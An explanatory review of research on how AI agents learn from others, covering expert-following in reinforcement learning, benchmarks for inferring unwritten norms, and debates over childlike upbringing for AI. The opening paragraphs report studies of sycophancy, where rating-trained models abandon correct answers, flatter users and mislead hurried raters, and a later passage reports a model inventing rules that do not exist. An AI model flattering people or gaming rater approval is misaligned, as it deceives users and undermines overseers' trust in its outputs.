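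Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, for example by giving up correct answers when questioned. They also analysed a large set of human choices between answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, so the ratings contained an incentive to agree. But ratings are not the only source of this tendency, because some of it was present before the training on ratings began.

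In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes AI models better at convincing people or better at the task itself. Their raters had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the model was no better at answering questions about a long text or at programming, but the raters accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programming tasks. The time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, but people who use AI at work are often in a hurry too.

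In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Training on such ratings would therefore probably increase flattery, even if every user rated honestly.

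### Why ordinary learners ignored an expert

Engineers collect the demonstrations and ratings that AI systems learn from. A young chimpanzee, by contrast, has to pick out what is useful while others go about their own business. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put artificial agents in a position similar to the chimpanzee's.

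The agents moved around a 13-by-13 grid with three goals that looked alike. An agent earned 1 point for the first goal it entered and 1 for each further goal in the correct order, but lost 1.5 for a wrong one. The order was hidden, and the goals were in new places in each episode (round of play). Expert agents collected their own rewards on the same grid and had no reason to help a learner. They turned from red to blue as they succeeded, so a learner could see how well they were doing.

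Ordinary reinforcement learners gained nothing from the experts' presence. The reason lies in how such a learner changes its policy after an episode:

change in policy = sum over all steps of (the change that would make the action taken more likely × the reward that followed)

If the reward is zero, the product is zero, whatever the learner saw. In an example from Ndousse and colleagues, a learner watches an expert pick up a key and open a door to a goal. Watching this does not change the learner's policy unless the learner receives some reward in that episode.

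They therefore also trained the learners to predict what they would see next. When the expert opens the door, the learner's prediction is wrong, and this error changes its network even if there is no reward. To predict well, the network has to represent what the expert is likely to do, but the learner doesn't have to copy the expert.

Agents trained alone stopped after a single goal, even with the prediction task, and so did agents trained among experts without that task. With both experts and the prediction task, most training runs produced learners that outperformed the experts, though some runs failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties for its mistakes, and then followed it. Like the copiers in Rogers's model, they benefited from trial and error that others had done.

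Here too, the agents came to rely on experts only when learning alone risked a penalty for wrong goals. The experts' skill also mattered. When the experts were imperfect, only one of five training runs produced a learner that outperformed them.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained learners to new worlds with new experts, without further training. One world had four goals, which allow six orders instead of two, and another was a maze with one hidden goal. The social learners did better there than agents trained alone or by imitation, and better than the experts they had learnt from. The social learners had learnt to use whichever expert was present, while the other agents had mainly learnt how to behave in the old world.

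After about 500,000 episodes in the constant company of experts, one learner relied on them so much that it stopped exploring when it was alone. The researchers then had it spend three-quarters of its episodes alone. It kept the ability to learn from experts, and when alone it did better than agents that had never had company.

Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes leads to social learning without any special mechanism. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which this happened. In one, by Borsa and colleagues, agents learnt from the effects of a teacher's actions. But Ndousse and colleagues note that these agents did better than solitary ones only when the teacher used information hidden from the learners.

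Learners can also choose whom to follow. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning* describes a method by Natasha Jaques (one of Ndousse's co-authors) and her colleagues. An agent estimates how much it would gain from behaving like each of the other agents, given its own preferences. An agent that prefers red apples can then copy one that is good at finding them and ignore one that collects green apples.

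### Remembering what the expert did

An agent that only follows an expert may have learnt nothing it can use later. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, devised a measure that takes this into account. They let the same agent attempt an unfamiliar task alone (score *S*), with an expert present throughout (*F*) and with an expert that leaves halfway (*H*). If the expert's own score is *E*, then

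cultural transmission = ½ × (*F* − *S*) ÷ *E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*) ÷ *E*

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. If the agent can only follow, it scores 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so the measure is 0.75. If it also remembers what the expert did, it scores 20 both times, and the measure is 1. The measure is zero if an agent ignores the expert or does just as well alone, because it reflects how much the agent gains from the expert rather than how skilled it is.

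Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a three-dimensional version of the goal game, with hills, obstacles and at least four goals. Each correct order also worked in reverse. With five goals, an agent that guessed an order had a chance of 2 ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or one in 12, of being right. The agents learnt by reinforcement learning alone, without recordings of people. The researchers then removed parts of the training to see which were necessary.

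| Part of the training | Purpose | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Retains what the agent saw earlier | No score, no transmission |
| Expert | Shows a correct order | No score, no transmission |
| Predicting where the expert is | Directs attention to the expert | No score, no transmission |
| Expert that comes and goes | Rewards remembering | Less transmission, poor recall |
| Tasks that get harder as the agent improves | Prepares it for complex worlds | Lower scores and less transmission in complex worlds |

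In a simple world, an agent with the first four of these parts learnt to move about, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the route. Finally, it began to test different orders itself and no longer needed the expert, so its transmission score fell back towards zero. Agents that trained without an expert never learnt to experiment in this way, so learning from the expert had made the agent better at learning alone.

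The fully trained agent could remember a route long after the expert had left. It continued to do well for several periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps. Bhoopchand and colleagues also gave it a two-action test, in which the expert went round the goals in one of two directions. In all 1,000 trials, the agent went in the same direction as the expert.

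This is clear evidence that the agent learnt from the expert, but not that it imitated bodily movements. It may have memorised a path or the order of the goals. The researchers did not test which by moving the goals after the expert left. They also used only one human demonstrator, a member of their own team.

The agent also relied too much on the expert. When the expert showed it a wrong route, it followed and kept to that route after the expert had gone. It had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had not learned to ignore a bad one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with experts of varying quality, so that they learn when to rely on others.

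### An expert in a larger world

These agents only had to find their way between goals. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested whether similar methods work in Multi-Agent Craftax, a game with more to learn that resembles the video game *Minecraft*. Agents look for food and water, fight off zombies and work towards 22 achievements, many of which require earlier ones. For example, an agent needs wood to build a table and a table to make a pickaxe.

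Ye and colleagues trained new agents alongside experts. Some agents could see the experts throughout, some only for the first 50 steps of each episode, and others never. The experts were active in every case, so their tools were available even to agents that could not see them. Agents that never saw an expert averaged 15.44 achievements, while those that always saw one averaged 14.44, or 15.44 if they also had the prediction task that Ndousse and colleagues introduced. The cultural transmission score was −0.056 without this task and −0.010 with it, with a margin of error of about 0.08 in both cases.

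Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not help agents learn from experts in this game. But the experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, while agents that never saw them averaged 15.44. Even if watching an expert had raised agents to the expert's level, the transmission score would have been only (15.84 − 15.44) ÷ 15.84, or about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that agents did not greatly surpass the experts by watching them, but it could not have detected a smaller benefit. A better test would use experts that can do much more than the learners can discover alone.

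The agents did benefit from what others built. In a separate experiment, four agents learnt together without an expert. An agent's own tables accounted for less than 10 per cent of its table use, compared with the 25 per cent expected if it had used everyone's tables equally. The agents also reached some of the harder achievements more often than agents that trained alone. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools, which let an agent skip building its own. An agent can use another's table without learning how to make one, so the result is evidence of sharing more than of social learning.

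### Useful maps without reading minds

Inverse reinforcement learning can take a lot of computation, because the learner has to predict how a demonstrator would behave under many possible goals. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could acquire an expert's knowledge of a place without inferring anything about the expert's goals or beliefs.

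Their simulated agents looked for rewards in a 10-by-10 grid with walls. Four squares held rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and each move that earned nothing carried a penalty of 1. An episode ended when the agent found a reward or had made 40 moves. A learner spent ten episodes with an expert that knew the grid well, then ten alone.

Some of the learners were habit learners, which stored only how good each action had proved in each square. Others were planners, which also built up a map of where each action led. Between moves, they replayed remembered steps on this map to improve their estimates. Keßler and colleagues gave both kinds one of two simple social cues:

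- Following: for part of the time, the learner chose the move that brought it closest to the expert.
- Bonus: when the expert took an action in a certain square, the learner raised its own estimate of that action's value there.

While the expert was present, learners with either cue did better than solitary agents, and those with the bonus matched the expert. After the expert left, habit learners that had followed it did worse than those that had always been alone. They knew little beyond the expert's usual paths and could not plan a way back to them. Planners that had followed the expert kept improving and ended up ahead of the learners that had received the bonus.

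The planners' maps also came to resemble the expert's more closely than solitary planners' maps did, especially near rewards. The social cues led the learners to the places the expert used, where they found out for themselves which moves were possible, so the maps became more alike without any direct transfer between them. This is similar to exposure in young orangutans.

The maps were still useful after parts of the task changed. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, performance dropped at first, but all the planners recovered. When they moved the starting squares, planners that had learnt from the expert still did better than those that had learnt alone. Habit learners that had followed the expert did badly in both tests.

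The bonus cue gives the learner more help than local enhancement, to which Keßler and colleagues compare it. Local enhancement only draws an animal to a place. The bonus identifies the action the expert took there, and the learner can perform the same action without having to solve the correspondence problem. The following cue requires less, since the learner only needs to know where the expert is.

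The simulations included no agents that infer an expert's goals, so they don't show how much such inference would add. The walls also stayed fixed during each simulation. A learner with an accurate map may have more trouble when a familiar path is blocked, particularly if it learnt the map by following an expert that always took the same route.

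## Whether AI agents can pick up unwritten rules

An artificial agent can learn where the rewards are by following an expert. In a community, it also has to learn which ways of getting them others will not accept. Suppose a care home buys a robot to hand out snacks. The residents may expect it to stay out of one part of the common room or to serve them in a certain order, though nobody has written this down. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why local rules are a hard test for AI.

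A language model's training data covers many common norms, so the model can often answer questions about them from memory. But the data can't include a custom that exists only in a single care home, such as keeping off part of the floor. A robot can't discover that custom by exploring the room either, because nothing physically stops it from crossing there. The only evidence is what people do and how they react when someone breaks the custom. Li and colleagues use the term "normative competence", taken from Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, for the ability to notice such reactions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust.

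### Fifty invented rules

NormGym is a simulated grid world with ten layouts, such as a café, a bank and a library. Six to ten agents, including a newcomer, run errands there. The newcomer might have to reach the counter and then leave by a certain door. A hidden rule applies to every agent. Li and colleagues made all 50 rules arbitrary so that an AI model could not simply recall them.

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
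|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom one and blue by the right one |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. When any agent breaks the rule, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The other agents are simple planning programs, and at least one ignores the rule so that the newcomer can see breaches. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each breach. At every step, it writes down its best guess at the rule.

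The newcomer then takes its last guess into six test runs, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, and can no longer revise it. Li and colleagues arranged each run so that the shortest route breaks the rule. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a breach, since an agent could avoid every breach by standing still. Some agents nearly did that. A network that Li and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached all its goals in the café when breaches and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, it reached 11 per cent of them and spent more than half its steps waiting.

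| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Humans, best performance per rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was told the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly worse in new layouts, which suggests that what they had learnt did not depend on the café's floor plan. Four smaller AI models almost never succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer systems, so these scores do not show the limit of what AI can do.

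Li and colleagues' human figure reflects only the best performance on each rule, because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure the average person. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. If each of four people had a 41 per cent chance of mastering a rule, at least one of them would do so 88 per cent of the time. The human figure is therefore compatible with an average person doing no better than Opus 5.

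### A false belief and 173 contrary moves

The AI models' guesses improved most after the models had broken the rule themselves, less after another agent had broken it, and hardly at all after other agents had followed it.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had concluded that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another colour group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none received a red cross. GPT-5.6 Sol kept this belief until step 96, when one of its own moves brought a penalty.

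In NormGym every breach brings a cross, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to show that the rule wasn't real. Even a learner who assumed that only one breach in ten gets punished should have stopped believing in it much sooner. On that assumption, if the rule had been real, the chance of seeing 173 breaches go unpunished would have been 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

The format of the test may explain some of this. The program described the newcomer's own penalties in words and kept them in its written memory, while other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the picture. An agent's own penalty can also be more informative, because a penalty received while following a guessed rule shows that the guess is wrong or incomplete. Neither is a good reason to ignore 173 moves. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and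 on their own breaches, though people don't always know what they learnt from.

The AI models also added rules that did not exist. In Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the true rule or the instructions. In one run it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas. Such additions may cause only a detour, which could be why Opus 5 still had the best score.

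Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying whatever the other agents did. They took eight rules on which it had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still scored perfectly on six and never mistook the habit for the rule, although in one case it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

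### Training on some rules, testing on others

Li and colleagues then tried to train a small AI model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn rules better. They used 33 of the rules for training and kept the other 17 for the test. In separate exercises, the model picked the hidden rule from a list, chose a permitted move, and judged whether another agent's move broke the rule.

Before training, the agent never completed a run on the 17 held-out rules without breaking a rule. After training on both choosing and judging moves, it succeeded in seven of 51 runs (13.7 per cent). No single exercise raised its success rate above 3.9 per cent. The combined training also nearly doubled the share of goals it reached, so part of the gain may come from better navigation.

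The model improved much more at the exercises themselves. After the combined training, it judged 83.6 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet in the full game it still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. It could apparently use other agents' behaviour when a question pointed to that behaviour, but did not do so unprompted. A larger AI model might gain more from the same training.

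### Inferring rules from what others avoid

AI agents can, in principle, learn rules by watching other agents follow them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that do this without seeing any sanctions. The agents pick apples beside a river, and the apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including one against taking apples from another agent's land. A newcomer with a list of 68 possible rules watched them for 300 steps.

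The newcomer assumes that the others want apples and plan sensibly. If one of them walks past an easy apple, a rule may be the reason. The newcomer updates its belief in each possible rule separately:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the action if the rule exists ÷ probability if it does not)

Suppose an agent near a neighbour's apple would leave it alone 95 per cent of the time if a rule forbade taking it, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. Each time a newcomer sees an agent leave such an apple, its odds that the rule exists rise 4.75-fold. A newcomer that starts out 5 per cent sure of the rule will be 96 per cent sure after four such observations. If it then sees an agent take an apple, the odds fall to a sixteenth of their previous value. A learner that updated its beliefs this way would soon have dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's false belief.

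After 300 steps, the newcomer had found 83 per cent of the five rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real. It had accepted roughly four true rules and nine false ones. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. It also tended to miss a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

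Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that reinforcement learners need millions of steps to learn norms from sanctions. But their own newcomer had a large head start because it already knew how its world worked, what the others wanted and the 68 possible rules. The language models in NormGym had to think of the possible rules themselves. Without sanctions, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer also cannot tell a norm from a convention that nobody enforces.

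In another experiment, old agents died and new ones replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties that applied to a single role, such as cleaning the river, disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A young cleaner had at most one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which rules to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway.

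### Learning what the group punishes

Sanctions show which regularities a group cares about. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave every agent a record of all the punishments in its group, but no rule to begin with. In one of their two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and a colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone therefore gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant.

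Agents can punish one another with a beam. Each agent trains a classifier to predict, from what the agent sees, whether the group would punish the agent in front of it. The agent earns a small extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would punish, and loses a little reward for punishing when it predicts that the group wouldn't. If some agents happen to punish planters of one colour early on, they lead others to do the same.

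Groups of these agents concentrated more on one colour and earned more in total than ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They did not punish less, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Chance events early on determined which norm took hold, and punishment then kept it in place.

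In the second game, in which agents clean up pollution, the benefit was smaller when agents learnt only from punishments they had observed themselves. It also faded unless Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after a certain point, possibly because once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will disapprove. But without further training of its classifier, an agent could not learn a new rule if the group's rules changed.

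### Why a pointless rule can help

Some human rules, such as which colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether such rules could help a group keep its useful ones in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Their agents ate 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps and reduced the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. Because of the delay, agents without any rule never learnt to avoid the poisonous berry.

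In other groups, when an agent ate the poisonous berry, the other agents saw it change colour. An agent that punished it gained 15 points, and the punished agent lost 35. The group therefore lost a net 20 points, as much as a poisoned agent loses over about seven berries. In a third set of groups, agents also changed colour after eating one particular harmless berry.

Agents with two forbidden berries learnt faster to avoid both, spent less time poisoned, and eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one, even though the additional rule seems as if it should only waste points. Some groups with one rule went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, but groups with two rules did not. Köster and colleagues suggest that more offences gave the agents more practice at punishing accurately, and that reliable punishment then taught them to comply.

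The pointless rule raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training, and later its drawbacks cancelled the benefit. The agents did not have to discover either rule, because the program marked offenders and rewarded whoever punished them. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning to enforce rules, but it did not test whether agents can work out what the rules are.

### When the only sanction is silence

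NormGym makes sanctions unusually easy to understand. The instructions tell the newcomer that a norm may apply and what a red cross means, and the cross appears immediately on whoever broke the rule. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a vaguer sanction in *Reading the Room*. Their newcomer joined AI agents discussing difficult exam questions. If its message broke a hidden rule, such as a requirement to write "drendal" instead of "and", the others replied only "No response."

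A newcomer with only a memory of earlier discussions rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. It did better with an extra component that edited its messages to fit the group. But when group members also had their own unenforced quirks, the newcomer copied those too. The versions that followed the real rule best generally copied the most quirks.

Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it does no harm. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harmful by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. In nearly all versions, the newcomer then got far fewer answers right and followed the rule much less often. Wynn and colleagues conclude that it kept copying even though this hurt its performance. By contrast, preschoolers in a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues copied fewer needless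 steps when copying had a downside.

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored irrelevant habits in NormGym, perhaps because a red cross is a clearer sanction than silence. But Li and colleagues tested it only on rules it had already mastered, and Wynn and colleagues used different and mostly smaller AI models. A fair comparison would test one AI model on the same rules with both kinds of sanction.

NormGym's other simplifications probably matter too. Real people sometimes overlook rule-breaking, so a newcomer cannot assume that whatever goes unpunished is allowed. People also change their rules, whereas NormGym's rule never changed during a run. The AI models' guesses improved little after the first 50 steps, which suggests that they might be slow to notice a change.

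Scripted neighbours also can't explain a rule or make allowances for a newcomer, which could make NormGym harder than a real care home. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated town where language-model agents could talk about norms. One smoker gradually accepted that he should not smoke indoors, and later reminded another agent of it. But that norm is familiar from training data, and the agents stated it, so the experiment does not test whether they could pick up an unspoken one.

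Newcomers in NormGym also can't sanction anyone. One that treated the rule as a hidden hazard, like an electric fence, would score as well as one that understood it as a norm. Three-year-olds corrected a puppet, which showed that they saw a difference between a mistake and an acceptable move. Researchers could similarly let AI newcomers decide when another agent deserves a red cross.

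## Whether AI should learn as children do

The best newcomer in NormGym succeeded in only slightly more than half of its runs. Some researchers think that AI would become better at learning from those around it, and perhaps more inventive, if it learnt as children do. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Children and young animals acquire local skills and rules largely through others.
2. The social routes explain this, and not inborn preparation alone.
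3. Present AI lacks something that these routes supply.
4. An AI given these routes would gain it.

There is good evidence that children and young animals learn from others, although they also have to practise a great deal alone. The claims about inborn preparation for this learning, and about AI, are harder to establish.

Even if all four premises are true, there may be an easier way to supply what is missing. The essayist Gwern points out that artificial agents could pool their experience directly, including the connections in their networks, while people can pass on only what fits into language. If one robot has learnt to open jars, an identical robot might need only a copy of its network. But this works only for what some machine has already learnt. A robot in a care home that no machine has visited before would still have to learn the home's customs from the residents.

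### What the advocates propose

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that AI systems lack new data. An AI system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves like a wave, could not have predicted the result. An agent that learns by reinforcement produces its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and finds nothing new. Other agents can prevent this by changing the world around it. For example, when cheetahs become faster, their prey must become faster too, and then the cheetahs must speed up again.

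Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope for "compounding innovation", in which each invention creates opportunities for the next, as in human technology. Copying alone cannot produce it, because someone has to do something new before others can copy it. They therefore want to combine competition, lasting relationships, social learning and language in one system. They acknowledge that each of these has had only partial success in AI so far, and they report no experiment that combines them.

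In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) want AI that can enter an existing culture. Researchers who study groups of artificial agents often let them develop their own conventions, but an infant is born among people who already have a language and customs. Kovač and colleagues list abilities that help infants join in, such as understanding pointing, and provide simulated rooms where researchers can test whether machines have these abilities.

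Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that people do much of an AI system's learning for it. Engineers choose its data, judge which sources are reliable and decide the order of its training, whereas a toddler with a new toy decides for himself whether to try it out, watch another child or listen to an adult. Dupoux and his colleagues propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them and selects what to learn from. The proposal is only a sketch so far, and they think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

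### The drives a child is born with

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Viteri imagines an AI that has a loving family, learns to play with others and grows into a wider community. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than the hardware or the learning algorithm.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that children usually play together because a drive in their brains makes them want to, not because somebody forces them. An AI without such a drive won't have a childlike upbringing even if it grows up in the same house as a child. If it does have the drive, its programmers must have put it there, so the upbringing does not explain everything. Byrnes imagines a machine that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years, unaffected by the loving family around it.

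Byrnes also doubts that predicting other people can replace a child's own motives. An AI trained only to predict what it sees and hears would say "I'm hungry" when other people were likely to say it. He expects that such an AI would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal would not improve its predictions.

Viteri accepts that programmers have to build something in, but thinks they can do so lightly, by shaping how the AI interacts with its surroundings. Ndousse and colleagues' results partly support him, because adding a simple prediction task got most of their agents to learn from experts. But the agents did so only because it helped them avoid penalties, and they had no drive for company to keep them near others when there was nothing to gain.

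The premise about social routes is only that inborn preparation is not enough by itself, and Byrnes's objection does not refute it. Bjorklund (2026), in *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?*, describes children's basic abilities as "skeletal at birth" and says they emerge through exploration, observation, imitation, play and social interaction. Byrnes mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who developed a grammatical sign language without exposure to one. This is strong evidence of inborn preparation, but the children developed the language together, after schools had brought them into contact.

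The objection does more damage to the premise that an AI would gain what children gain if it had the same company. Its developers would first have to build in some of what a child brings:

- **Attention to others.** This may be easy to supply. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants' preference for faces comes down to a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a white background.
- **A reason to care how others react.** A mother's smile encourages babbling only if the baby enjoys it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that cooperating animals do not learn relationships from a blank slate. In mammals, touch and eye contact release the hormone oxytocin, which helps mother and young to bond. Engineers can reward a machine for approval, but training on people's ratings already does this, and it encourages flattery.
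- **Rules for switching between ways of learning.** A child who fails alone may watch somebody or ask for help. Dupoux and colleagues would build such rules into their controller from the start.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest using simulated evolution to find suitable starting settings for learning. Each agent would inherit its settings and learn throughout a simulated life, and the program would then adjust the settings according to how well the agent had done. Each life would provide only one result for adjusting the settings, and a million lives of a million learning examples each would mean processing a trillion examples. People would still have to design the environments and decide what counts as doing well.

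### What language models already have

A language model trained on books and web pages has already learnt socially from millions of people. In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues described large AI models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing and print. In their view, these models help people use what others have found out.

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik distinguished transmitting knowledge, which means passing on what others know, from discovering it, which requires a learner to test ideas against the world and revise them. Yiu says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that AI models can summarise conventional wisdom but cannot change or improve on it as a child can.

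In one test, children aged three to seven, adults and AI models had to choose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could pick a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The children chose a suitable object 85 per cent of the time and the adults 95 per cent, while the models ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. Even in 2023, the best model was only ten percentage points behind the children.

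AI can now improve on conventional wisdom, contrary to earlier claims. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs. These systems did not develop by playing with peers, so invention does not require a childlike upbringing.

Mathematics suits AI particularly well because a computer can check a proof without observing the outside world. To learn the result of the double-slit experiment, somebody had to set up the slits and look. For questions that only observation can answer, therefore, the discoveries of 2026 do not refute Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' point about new data. But an AI system could get such data by running experiments, which need not involve other learners.

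Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still sees a difference, and explains it partly with the story of stone soup. In the folk tale, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. The comparison fits AI well in one respect, because even its new proofs build on mathematics that people had written down. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the proofs are no less new for that.

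Present AI has trouble learning customs that nobody has written down, and it depends on people to judge the sources of its training data. These gaps are narrower than a lack of culture or inventiveness. Dupoux and colleagues make the broader claim that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed, which is too strong if learning includes what a system works out while it is running. NormGym's newcomers inferred some rules and applied them in new places, though they kept what they had learnt in written notes and their networks did not change.

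### Giving an agent a partner

Kovač and colleagues tested whether simple artificial agents could learn to use a partner's help. An agent had to find a hidden apple, and a scripted partner pointed to the object that would release it. The agents practised with five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, and separately learnt to open a door without a partner. They then faced two doors, with the partner pointing to the correct one. They succeeded in 95.2 per cent of the practised tasks but only 45.2 per cent of those with two doors, no better than guessing. They had learnt to respond to pointing in five situations but did not apply what they had learnt to a sixth. Fourteen-month-old children can use an adult's pointing to find a hidden toy.

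Another test used a task in which one partner passed a marble and the other pushed it to a target. Children who have played one role in such a task learn the other role faster. The agents did not, and those that had practised pushing the marble without a partner learnt to pass it slightly sooner than those that had practised with one.

Kovač and colleagues had more success with scaffolding, which is help that a partner gradually withdraws. In the full task, an agent had to make eye contact, say "Help, please" and then follow hints such as "hot" and "cold". Agents that trained only on the full task failed, but those that began with a mixture of easier and harder versions learnt it. They learnt faster when the mixture included versions in which the partner fetched the apple for them. The result is better evidence for graded practice than for learning with a partner, because the researchers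 chose the versions and a graded series of tasks can help even a learner that has no partner.

These agents were small networks that started with no knowledge of people. Kovač and colleagues also tried language models, of which GPT-4 did best. 75 per cent of the time, it chose the box whose colour the partner had named, but this fell to 55 per cent when the examples it had seen involved other objects. Newer models would probably do better at these tasks, but they have learnt about pointing and asking for help from human text, so they are a poor test of whether an AI could learn these things from a partner alone.

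### Do machines play?

The nearest counterpart to social play in AI is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that this works better than training against a grandmaster, because a beginner would never win and so would never get a reward to learn from. A copy is about as good as the learner and improves along with it. Young animals also often play with partners near their own level, and in both cases mistakes do little harm.

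Unlike a rat at play, a program in self-play plays every game to win, and its practice games are the same as the games it is training for. Self-play also tends to stop teaching the program anything new. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The developers of AlphaStar, a program for the computer game *StarCraft II*, reduced this problem by training it against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies.

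Self-play can produce skills that researchers do not directly reward. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on simulated teams that played hide-and-seek and were rewarded only for hiding and finding. The hiders learnt to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learnt to climb over on ramps, and the hiders then learnt to lock the ramps away. In five new tasks, agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones on three, by fairly small margins. Practice in one game seems to be of limited use in other tasks, much as play-fighting did not make meerkats better fighters.

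Robot researchers use "play" differently. Corey Lynch and colleagues (2019) had people steer a simulated robot arm by remote control however they liked, opening drawers, pressing buttons and pushing blocks around. A policy trained on recordings of this play succeeded in 85.5 per cent of attempts at 18 tasks, compared with 70.3 per cent for policies trained on demonstrations of each task. The policy trained on play also tended to try again after failing.

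Like play, this handling of objects is varied and has no fixed purpose. But people did the playing, and the robot only learnt from the recordings. It did not choose what to try, and it had no playmate whose reactions it had to consider. Dupoux and colleagues add that relying on remote control limits how quickly robots can acquire new skills. Agents rewarded for finding something new come closer to choosing their own activities, but researchers have used such rewards mainly in video games and much less with robots.

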